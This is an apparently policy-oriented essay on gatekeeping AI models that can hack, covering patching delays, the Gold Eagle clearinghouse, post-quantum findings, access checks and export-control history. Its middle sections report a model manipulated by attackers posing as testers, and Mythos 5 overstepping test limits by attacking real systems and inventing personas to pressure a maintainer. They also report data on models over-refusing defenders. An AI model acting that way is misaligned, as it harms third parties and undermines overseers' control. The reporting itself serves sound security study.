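Developers must still add a finished patch to the versions people run, and owners must then install it. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses fixes that developers have added only to a project's main code. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack. Owners have most reason to fix these flaws, so installation may well be slower for the rest. If maintainers cleared their backlog, installation would probably become the slowest step.

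### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to organise the work centrally. In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. The Treasury leads it, with help from the Defense Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CERT/CC runs the system that receives reports, where software and AI are meant to remove duplicates, check the findings and rank them. Analysts can then coordinate a fix with the product's maker.

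Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that did this before reports reached maintainers would be valuable. It would help with the problem Stenberg described. But taking part is voluntary, and most researchers will still write to the maintainer directly, so duplicates will keep arriving. Moussouris also doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts. If it doesn't, reports could wait weeks or months in a new queue.

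Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the government could do more good once a fix exists, by telling operators of power plants and hospitals which flaws matter and what to do about them. Officials know which systems foreign spies and criminal gangs target, and most maintainers don't. Advising operators seems a better use of a small staff than checking raw findings, which companies have become good at. Alex Stamos, who opposed the June export order, argued that the government should rebuild CISA, which had this job until Trump cut it back.

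A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for hackers. Companies that share such information had uncertain legal protection. When the clearinghouse launched, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that Congress had authorised that protection only until 30 September. Moussouris wanted the Treasury to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

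### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Some flaws have no patch because they are in a standard that thousands of products share. Public-key cryptography lets two computers exchange secrets without any earlier contact, and most of the internet relies on two older kinds, RSA and elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST published replacements in 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

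In November 2026 Anthropic found a faster quantum attack on some of those problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains why the standards survive. If *n* is the size of each block in the lattice and the number of blocks is fixed, the attack takes about

*n*^(*O*(log *n*))

steps, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. But the two standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the speed-up hardly touches them. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking their smallest versions.

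Anthropic showed the results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. Publishing quickly made sense because no working system was in danger and the people choosing future standards needed to know about the results. The cryptographers expect better attacks to follow. They advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, build systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics.

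On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's new standards. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to those standards faster. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar appeals from British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies.

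Outsiders had to guess how worried to be. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing and warned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). British officials saw no immediate threat. Experts interviewed before the joint statement saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to hurry (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

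Two of the steps in the head-start inequality, finding the flaw and writing the repair, are largely done in this case because the replacement standards exist. Nearly all the remaining time will go to installing them in browsers, bank cards, medical devices and many other systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in several years, and now aim for the first half of 2027. A small hospital with old equipment will struggle to move that quickly.

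A head start also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for *S* years, the owner needs *M* years to change systems, and attackers need *A* years to break the old one, the data are safe only if

*S* + *M* < *A*.

The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If a hospital must keep its records private for 20 years and needs three years to switch to new encryption, the records are safe only if it will be more than 23 years before attackers can break its current encryption.

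The companies announced the weaknesses but withheld the details, an approach similar to Project Zero's 2025 policy. The announcement gives owners of the affected systems a reason to act, but rival laboratories also learn from it that a search would succeed. That knowledge is more useful to them when they can have a model search for weeks. The warning was still probably right, because so many systems had to be replaced that nobody could have organised their replacement in secret.

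### One flaw or the ability to find flaws

The cryptography case only partly fits the comparison that supporters of staged release draw with coordinated disclosure. The lattice paper and the secret methods are specific findings, which is what coordinated disclosure deals with. But Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which restricts the search for flaws as well. Those safeguards may also hinder the cryptographers who need to test the replacement standards. CIRG wants the laboratories to share which systems they attacked, how hard they tried and what failed.

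A researcher who withholds a flaw from the public still gives the software's maker everything needed to repair it, and other defenders lose little by waiting. But when a developer withholds a model, most software makers get neither the model nor a list of flaws in their code. In April, a small software company outside Glasswing could not have used the head start to fix its own code unless a partner happened to examine that code.

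Coordinated disclosure and staged release also end differently. A flaw no longer needs to be kept secret once enough people have installed the fix. The need to restrict a model that finds flaws has no such end point, because programmers write new code every day and later models find flaws that earlier ones missed. A developer can set a date for wider access, as *Asymmetry by Design* proposed with its 90-day window, and the date would push companies with early access to work faster. But in coordinated disclosure, the software maker facing the deadline already knows what to fix, while most of the makers exposed by a model's general release would find out only when it was released.

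## Whether a gatekeeper can tell defenders from attackers

Verified access, partner lists and nationality rules give a model to some people and withhold it from others, so they work only if whoever runs them can tell defenders from attackers. Choosing whom to tell is easier in coordinated disclosure, because someone who finds a flaw usually knows who makes the software, whereas a model that can attack almost any software has no such obvious recipient.

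### Identity, intent and purpose

A gatekeeper may have to judge who a user is, what the user intends, and what a particular request is for, and getting one of these right doesn't guarantee getting the others right.

Identity is easier to check than intent or the purpose of a request because there are records, such as passports and company registers. Intent is about the future, and it can change. An engineer who passes every check may later lose their job and want revenge, or a foreign intelligence service may threaten their family. The purpose of a request can also differ from the user's general intent. An honest penetration tester may copy the wrong internet address and attack a company that never agreed to a test, and a criminal may want help securing their own server.

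A gatekeeper who relies on partner lists or nationality rules judges the group a user belongs to instead of the user's intent. With a partner list, the gatekeeper assumes that everyone with a login at a trusted company is trustworthy. With a nationality rule, the gatekeeper treats citizenship as a clue to whom someone works for. Both are easy to apply, but neither helps determine what a request is for.

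### Proving that a flaw is exploitable

Suppose a tester finds a flaw in the software a hospital uses to book appointments. The supplier gets hundreds of reports and won't act without proof, so the tester asks a model for a short program that uses the flaw to read one dummy record.

An attacker who had found the same flaw could ask for the same program, then make the small changes needed to target another hospital and read real records, without AI. The tester could paste in a letter of permission from the hospital, but so could the attacker, and the model can't phone the hospital to check. Even if the model correctly decides that the tester has permission, anyone who gets a copy of the program can use it against any other hospital that hasn't fixed the flaw.

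Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that developers judge requests by their technical content instead of the user's stated intent. For example, a request to scan a private program becomes more dangerous as it asks the model to do more. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security weaknesses contributes a little. Writing an exploit for any weakness found contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds vulnerable machines online and runs the exploit against them, it is doing nearly the whole attack. A developer would weigh this contribution along with the possible harm, the skill involved, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests.

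Grading requests by their content should at least make refusals more consistent. When Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different opening words, all three refused one and carried out the other. But the hospital tester's request would still fall in the middle of the scale, where defenders and attackers both have good reasons to ask. The grade can show how much damage a wrong decision might do, but not whether this user would do that damage. An attacker can also split an attack into many small requests that each get a low grade, as Linder and colleagues acknowledge.

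Anthropic mostly avoids guessing whether members of the general public are defenders or attackers. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block high-risk "dual-use" requests (those useful to both sides) no matter who is asking. Verified users get more help, but OpenAI warns approved Daybreak customers that its systems may still block a request that is too ambiguous.

### What a good check lets through

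Even an accurate check makes many mistakes when attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply for access, 0.5% of them are malicious, and the check passes 95% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones.

| | Honest | Malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 99,500 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Admitted | 94,525 | 50 | 94,575 |
| Refused | 4,975 | 450 | 5,425 |

The check stops nine out of ten attackers, but 92% of the people it refuses are honest, because honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 199 to 1. It still reduces the share of attackers from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 of the people admitted.

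Whether 50 attackers are too many depends on how much harm each could do. Under the earlier rule, access is worth granting here if admitting an attacker does, on average, less than about 1,890 times as much harm as admitting a defender does good. Without the check, the limit would be 199 times. Granting access for many defensive tasks, such as checking whether a reported flaw is real, would probably pass this test easily.

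Averages are a poor guide when a single attacker could cause a disaster. If each of the 50 attackers admitted had an independent 5% chance of causing a long regional power cut, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer could admit no more than two attackers. With the same check and share of malicious applicants, it could consider only about 4,000 people and would admit some 3,800 defenders. Fifty attackers is therefore too many for tools that can attack a power grid, which is a good reason to keep the top tier small.

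Allowing retries changes the numbers a lot. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt after a failed identity check. If everyone in the example had three independent attempts, the check would refuse only about 12 honest people but admit about 136 attackers. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone whose country the scheme doesn't cover will fail every time, and a forger may learn from each failure, so the check would probably refuse more honest people and admit more attackers than these figures suggest.

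A nationality rule would make different mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants are citizens of a hostile state, and 300 of the 500 attackers are among them. Excluding that country's citizens would stop 300 attackers and 9,700 honest people, and let in the other 200 attackers. This is worse than the individual check on every count. A supporter could reply that the 300 may be more dangerous because they work for a government, but a government is also better able than a criminal to get a passport from another country.

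### Attackers who said they were testers

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows that a model can badly misjudge its users' intent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the operators got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude lacked the context to connect it to the larger attack. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

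The scale of the activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the group in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the operation's extent and banning accounts as it found them. The attackers had to check Claude's work because its output included exaggerated and fabricated findings.

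Anthropic introduced its current tiers after the campaign. The evidence they require should stop someone who merely claims to work for a testing firm, but monitoring would still be the main defence against a state that uses a real one. Monitoring caught the group in 2025, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

In April 2026 a different group gained access to Mythos Preview without applying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and were still using the model two weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised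 access through a supplier's systems.

Anthropic could not have stopped these people by choosing its partners more carefully. In the example above, they would be extra users missing from the table. The list has only about 50 organisations, but many more people work for them and their suppliers, and some of those people can reach the model. Nobody came to harm, apparently because the group showed restraint. Hardware keys and approved internet addresses now make a stolen login harder to use, but they do less to stop an authorised person from sharing what they get.

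These cases can't show how often gatekeepers fail, because they are only the ones that were discovered. A patient attacker who sends a few requests a day may never be noticed.

### How often safeguards refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refused requests from people known to be defenders. It examined 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

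| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways to attack a computer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms that attackers also use, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of those in which they didn't. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for riskier help, so Campbell and colleagues reworded requests to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, since a model that refuses a request once may accept it the next time.

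It is reasonable for a model not to rely on a typed claim of permission, because the spies in 2025 used that kind of claim. The students had no way to prove their permission, but verified access can supply that proof from outside the conversation.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Newer figures suggest that the trade-off remains but developers can improve both sides of it. In tests with its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported fewer mistaken blocks with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, though more than with Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and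 Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before.

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts in jailbreak tests, which are designed to get past its refusals. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5's new classifier stops the jailbreak behind the June export order more than 99% of the time. But that figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one.

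Base rates matter for requests as well as applicants. Fable 5's classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. If the true figure was 4% and 0.5% of all sessions were malicious, at least seven in eight interrupted sessions were legitimate, even if the classifiers caught every malicious one. A wrongful refusal usually delays a programmer by a few minutes, but it can do much more harm during a break-in. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that restricted models slow down responders while attackers work without such limits.

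### When the user is honest and the model attacks

Knowing the user's identity and intentions is not enough if the model does something the user never wanted. In July 2026 AISI, which any sensible gatekeeper would approve, was testing seven models on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the other was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

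In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, as a step that might help it finish the exercise. When the project's maintainer hesitated, the model invented several people to press for approval. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when a security alert flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

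AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told them to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. These conditions only partly explain the behaviour, because the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had what it needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

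Anthropic has described four other incidents in which Claude reached real systems during security tests. The tester had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million test transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

The higher tiers of verified access are closer to AISI's set-up than ordinary accounts are, because their users often need to connect a model with relaxed safeguards to a network. AISI warned that capable models could cause harm when used by people with privileged access, even if nobody deliberately misused them. Stricter checks on those people would not prevent this kind of harm.

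Limiting what the model can reach would help more. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. A provider could go further and let a hosted model connect only to servers whose owners have proved that they control them and agreed to the test. This would stop a model that strays from its task or an honest tester who types the wrong address. It would also make a malicious user's intentions matter less while the model is doing the attacking, though that user could still copy an exploit and run it from another computer.

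## What export controls on encryption achieved

Long before AI models could hack, American officials had trouble telling defenders from attackers when they tried to keep strong encryption from foreign governments. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer looks no different from one good enough for top-secret messages. The US government therefore limited the strength of most encryption that companies could export.

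### The 40-bit limit

Until 1983 every exporter of encryption needed an individual licence from the State Department, because encryption was on the US Munitions List along with weapons. The department could take as long as it wanted and did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold the same thing. Courts could not review its decisions. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, says the controls had two main purposes, which were to delay the spread of strong encryption so that intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages, and to let officials learn from licence applications what companies were developing.

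In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve mass-market software for export if its keys were no longer than 40 bits and it used one of two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security. The National Research Council could find no technical basis for the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. Some trusted customers could get stronger encryption. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American companies could usually get a licence to use stronger products in their foreign offices.

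A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. If a computer tests *r* keys per second, a full search takes

2ᵏ / *r*

seconds. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested about 830,000 keys per second on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The table shows how long a full search would take at that speed.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 keys per second | On a machine a million times faster |
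|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 1.3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2,750 years | 1 day |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ years |

The student found the key after eight days, about as long as expected, since a search covers half the possible keys on average. The 56-bit row is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. In July 1998 the digital-rights group EFF found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. No plausible improvement in ordinary computers would make a full search of 128-bit keys practical.

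Even 40-bit keys were a nuisance for the intelligence agencies. Diffie and Landau explain that an agency intercepting messages in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide whether each one is worth recording. The faster machine in the table could break a single 40-bit message almost at once, but might need up to 15 days to break a million.

### Key escrow

The government also tried to promote strong encryption that it could still decrypt. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts that officials with legal authority could combine to decrypt a conversation. Hardly anyone bought the chip.

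After Clipper, officials offered easier exports in return for similar access. In 1995 they proposed to relax the rules for 64-bit encryption software if a suitable party held the keys. For 1997 and 1998 they let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which was much the same idea under a new name. American software companies made about half their sales abroad and didn't want to maintain two versions of each product, so a condition on exports would also have shaped what people used in the United States.

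Foreign customers had little reason to want a product whose keys the US government could obtain. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) quotes an advisory committee's complaint that European governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow failed mainly because industry warned that it would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad.

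### How the controls gave way

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book. It maintained that it could control source code in electronic form, but it never claimed that the First Amendment did not protect the same code on paper.

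Foreign companies were also making their own encryption products. In 1999 Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997, and at least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES. The German company Brokat benefited from the controls by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of Hoffman's survey, and a count of products doesn't measure how many people used them. Some foreign products were also poor, and the National Research Council found a British one that accepted keys a single character long.

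Two court cases added to the pressure. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he had written. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and sued when it told him he did. Lawfare reports this as a refusal of permission, while Diffie and Landau write that he never applied for a licence. A district court and then, in 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the controls violated his right to free speech. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rules changed before the rehearing.

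Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In his case, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. Neither case therefore produced a binding ruling striking down the controls, though the government had good reason to fear one.

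Courts have not settled how far this protection goes. In February 2026 an appeals court ruled against a publisher of computer files for 3D-printed guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the publisher had not shown that its own code was expressive. A publisher of model weights would find that test harder to pass, because people cannot read weights as they read source code. Lawfare argues that Bernstein's protection should not extend to weights.

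The government relaxed the controls in steps. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose export rules are less strict. In September 1998, two months after EFF broke a 56-bit key, the government allowed freer exports of 56-bit products. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption. In 1999 five committees of the House of Representatives passed versions of a bill to relax the controls, and in September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would do much the same by regulation. The new rules came out on 14 January 2000.

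### What is left of the rules

Under the 2000 rules, key length mostly stopped mattering. Companies could export widely sold products after a single review, which officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online if they notified the Commerce Department. Sales to foreign governments, and products for protecting large communications networks, stayed under tighter control. Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise, since national communications systems were the intelligence agencies' main target. Later that year the department further eased exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

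Encryption is still on the control list, but a licence exception covers most products and destinations. Some products still need a review before export, and some exporters have to report their sales. Since 2021, people who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Zeitouni (2022) concludes that the export rules do not comprehensively control open-source software.

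### Did the controls buy time?

Officials thought the controls worked. In her *Statement for the Record* to Congress in July 1999, Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, said that much of the world's communication was still unencrypted (McNamara, 1999). She warned that lifting the controls at once would speed up adversaries' use of encryption and deprive the agency of vital intelligence. She also valued the licence reviews because they showed the agency what companies were exporting, to whom and why. In 2001 the Commerce Department wrote that the controls "can be very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

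The National Research Council, which wanted looser rules, concluded that the export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products such as word processors. People could download strong encryption separately, but most didn't. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls, yet they write that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

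The export rules also weakened the encryption Americans used, even though no law limited its strength within the US. Netscape sold a 128-bit browser in American shops and put a 40-bit version online, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans took the download because it was more convenient. The fact that encryption wasn't widespread in the US either is therefore weak evidence that most people didn't care about it.

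The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, but nobody can say by how many years. They couldn't affect the encryption that major powers designed for themselves. They mostly affected people who used whatever came with their computers, including businesses that needed protection. The National Research Council describes a break-in at a multinational company's support office in China. The intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

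The benefit is harder to judge. The agencies have kept secret most of what they learned from messages they could read because of the controls, so outsiders cannot weigh it against such losses.

### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The controls also caused a problem that appeared 15 years after the government relaxed them. In the 1990s, companies built weak "export-grade" encryption into the software that secures websites so that they could sell it abroad. A browser and a server would agree on a cipher that both supported, which might be a weak one if the browser was an exported version. After 2000 nobody needed the weak ciphers, but many servers still accepted them.

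In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited this. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server, for instance on a shared wireless network, changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key of the kind the old rules had allowed. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Servers often used the same weak key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who broke it once could use it against many visitors. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the NSA website's key for about $100, though this gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

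Logjam, which another team announced in May 2015, had a similar effect but exploited a flaw in the security protocol itself, so it worked against all modern browsers. It attacked a different method of agreeing on keys, for which many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for one such number, the team could break each connection that used it in about a minute. The team's paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 82% of the vulnerable servers shared one number. Since 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable, a week of calculations for that number was enough to expose about 7% of the million.

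The figures below come from internet-wide scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) for FREAK and by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) for Logjam.

| Servers | Open to FREAK when announced | Open to Logjam when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Websites at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | Not given |
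| Mail servers that offer encryption | Not given | 14.8% |

An attacker could have exploited these servers, but the number of actual victims is unknown. Many administrators acted fast, and the share soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. The export rules deserve only part of the blame, since software makers had 15 years to remove the old ciphers. But they would have had little reason to create those ciphers without the rules.

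### Comparing encryption with models

Sherman (2026) argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. The main reason is that anyone who has a file can copy it almost for free, which is also true of AI models. Models can be much larger than encryption programs, but this hardly matters when people can copy the file over a fast internet connection in minutes. Supporters of PGP could fit the whole program into a book, while GLM-5.3's 700 billion weights would fill about 470 million pages, at one byte per weight and 1,500 bytes per page.

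Building an AI model is much harder than writing an encryption program. One programmer who was new to cryptography wrote PGP, while only a few companies can train a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The Commerce Department argued that export controls work when there are few suppliers, and that argument therefore fits AI models better than it fitted encryption. But open-weight developers matched Mythos Preview in five to seven months, while strong encryption took years to become common.

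The encryption controls worked best on people who didn't care enough to look for stronger encryption, and an intelligence agency could learn a lot from those people. A criminal who plans to break into a hospital's network will probably look for the best model available, so a restriction that only makes good tools inconvenient to get should delay attackers less than it delayed ordinary computer users in the 1990s.

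Hosted access gives governments and developers an option they lacked with encryption, because a developer can change the safeguards on a hosted model for everyone at once. Anthropic did this when it added a classifier to Fable 5. Netscape couldn't take back a browser it had sold abroad, and it could repair a weakness only if the user installed an update. An outdated restriction on a hosted model is therefore less likely to last 15 years, as the export-grade ciphers did. Open weights are more like PGP, because nobody can recall them.

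Wide use of AI models that can hack also affects the public differently from wide use of encryption. If a criminal encrypts his messages, the police may lose evidence, but everyone else's encryption still works. The National Research Council reasonably concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. But a criminal with a model that writes exploits can attack people who have never used AI. EFF, which fought the encryption controls in court, makes a similar case against controls on models. It argues that keeping the best AI from the public threatens people's rights without making them safer. This argument is more persuasive for models that find flaws than for models that write exploits.

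The US government made a similar distinction when it relaxed its encryption rules. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* lists "cryptanalytic items", specialised tools for breaking other people's encryption, as one of the two kinds of product that still needed a licence. A model that writes exploits is more like those tools than like PGP.

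## What export controls on intrusion software achieved

In 2013 governments agreed to control exports of some tools for breaking into computers, so these controls are a closer precedent for AI models that can hack than the encryption rules are. The controls targeted companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but the first American version would also have required licences for much of the work of finding and fixing software flaws.

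### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, a Cold War body that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The Arms Control Association points out that CoCom's members could veto each other's exports, while Wassenaar's cannot.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement change its control lists by consensus, according to the arrangement's *About Us*, and each then decides under its own law whether to allow a particular sale. If Italy licenses a sale of spyware to Egypt, Germany can complain but can't stop it. The arrangement isn't a treaty, and a member that applies the lists loosely faces no penalty.

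Russia is a member of the group, so it can block any addition to the lists. China and Israel are not members, though Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* notes that Israel adopted the 2013 entries as soon as members announced them. Agreement has become harder since Russia invaded Ukraine. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports in *Dual-use and arms trade controls* that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that more states are now adopting the blocked controls on their own. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* mentions changes to the entries for lasers, parachutes and paragliders, but does not mention AI models.

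### What the 2013 entries covered

Reports in the early 2010s linked Western surveillance products to human rights abuses in countries such as Bahrain and Libya. Britain proposed a control on intrusion software, according to Export Law Blog, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted one in December 2013.

A program counts as intrusion software under the definition if it meets two conditions. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't affect the rest of the computer). Second, it must extract data, change system or user data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside. Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copy-protection software are exempt.

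The attack that GPT-6 Astra built to escape a hardened browser and run commands on the computer would meet both parts of the definition of intrusion software. The packets that crashed OpenBSD would not, because they took no data and ran no outside instructions. The definition doesn't depend on whether the computer's owner agreed, so a penetration tester's exploit and a spy's can both be intrusion software.

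But the lists do not control intrusion software itself. A presentation by the Wassenaar Arrangement explains that otherwise any infected device could be a potential export violation. A traveller who unknowingly carried spyware abroad on a phone would have exported it. The lists instead control three things around it:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
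- software specially designed for the same purposes
- technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software

A spyware company typically sells a government a control system that infects phones and collects what the spyware sends back. The export-control entries cover the control system but not the program on the victim's phone. Access Now, a digital-rights group, blames this distinction for some of the confusion that followed.

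### Why defenders objected

Defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. In a critique of the new entries, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) give the example of Detours, a Microsoft code library that programmers use to monitor and repair running software. It intercepts a program's normal execution path, as the definition describes. BlackIce, an early Windows firewall, installed itself by changing how the operating system ran.

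Leaving exploits off the list did not solve this problem, because defenders also need to automate their work. Researchers run captured malicious programs in a sealed environment, called a malware sandbox, and send them commands to see how they respond. The sandbox therefore fits the entries as a system designed to communicate with intrusion software. So does a program that automatically generates exploits to show a software maker which flaws an attacker could really use.

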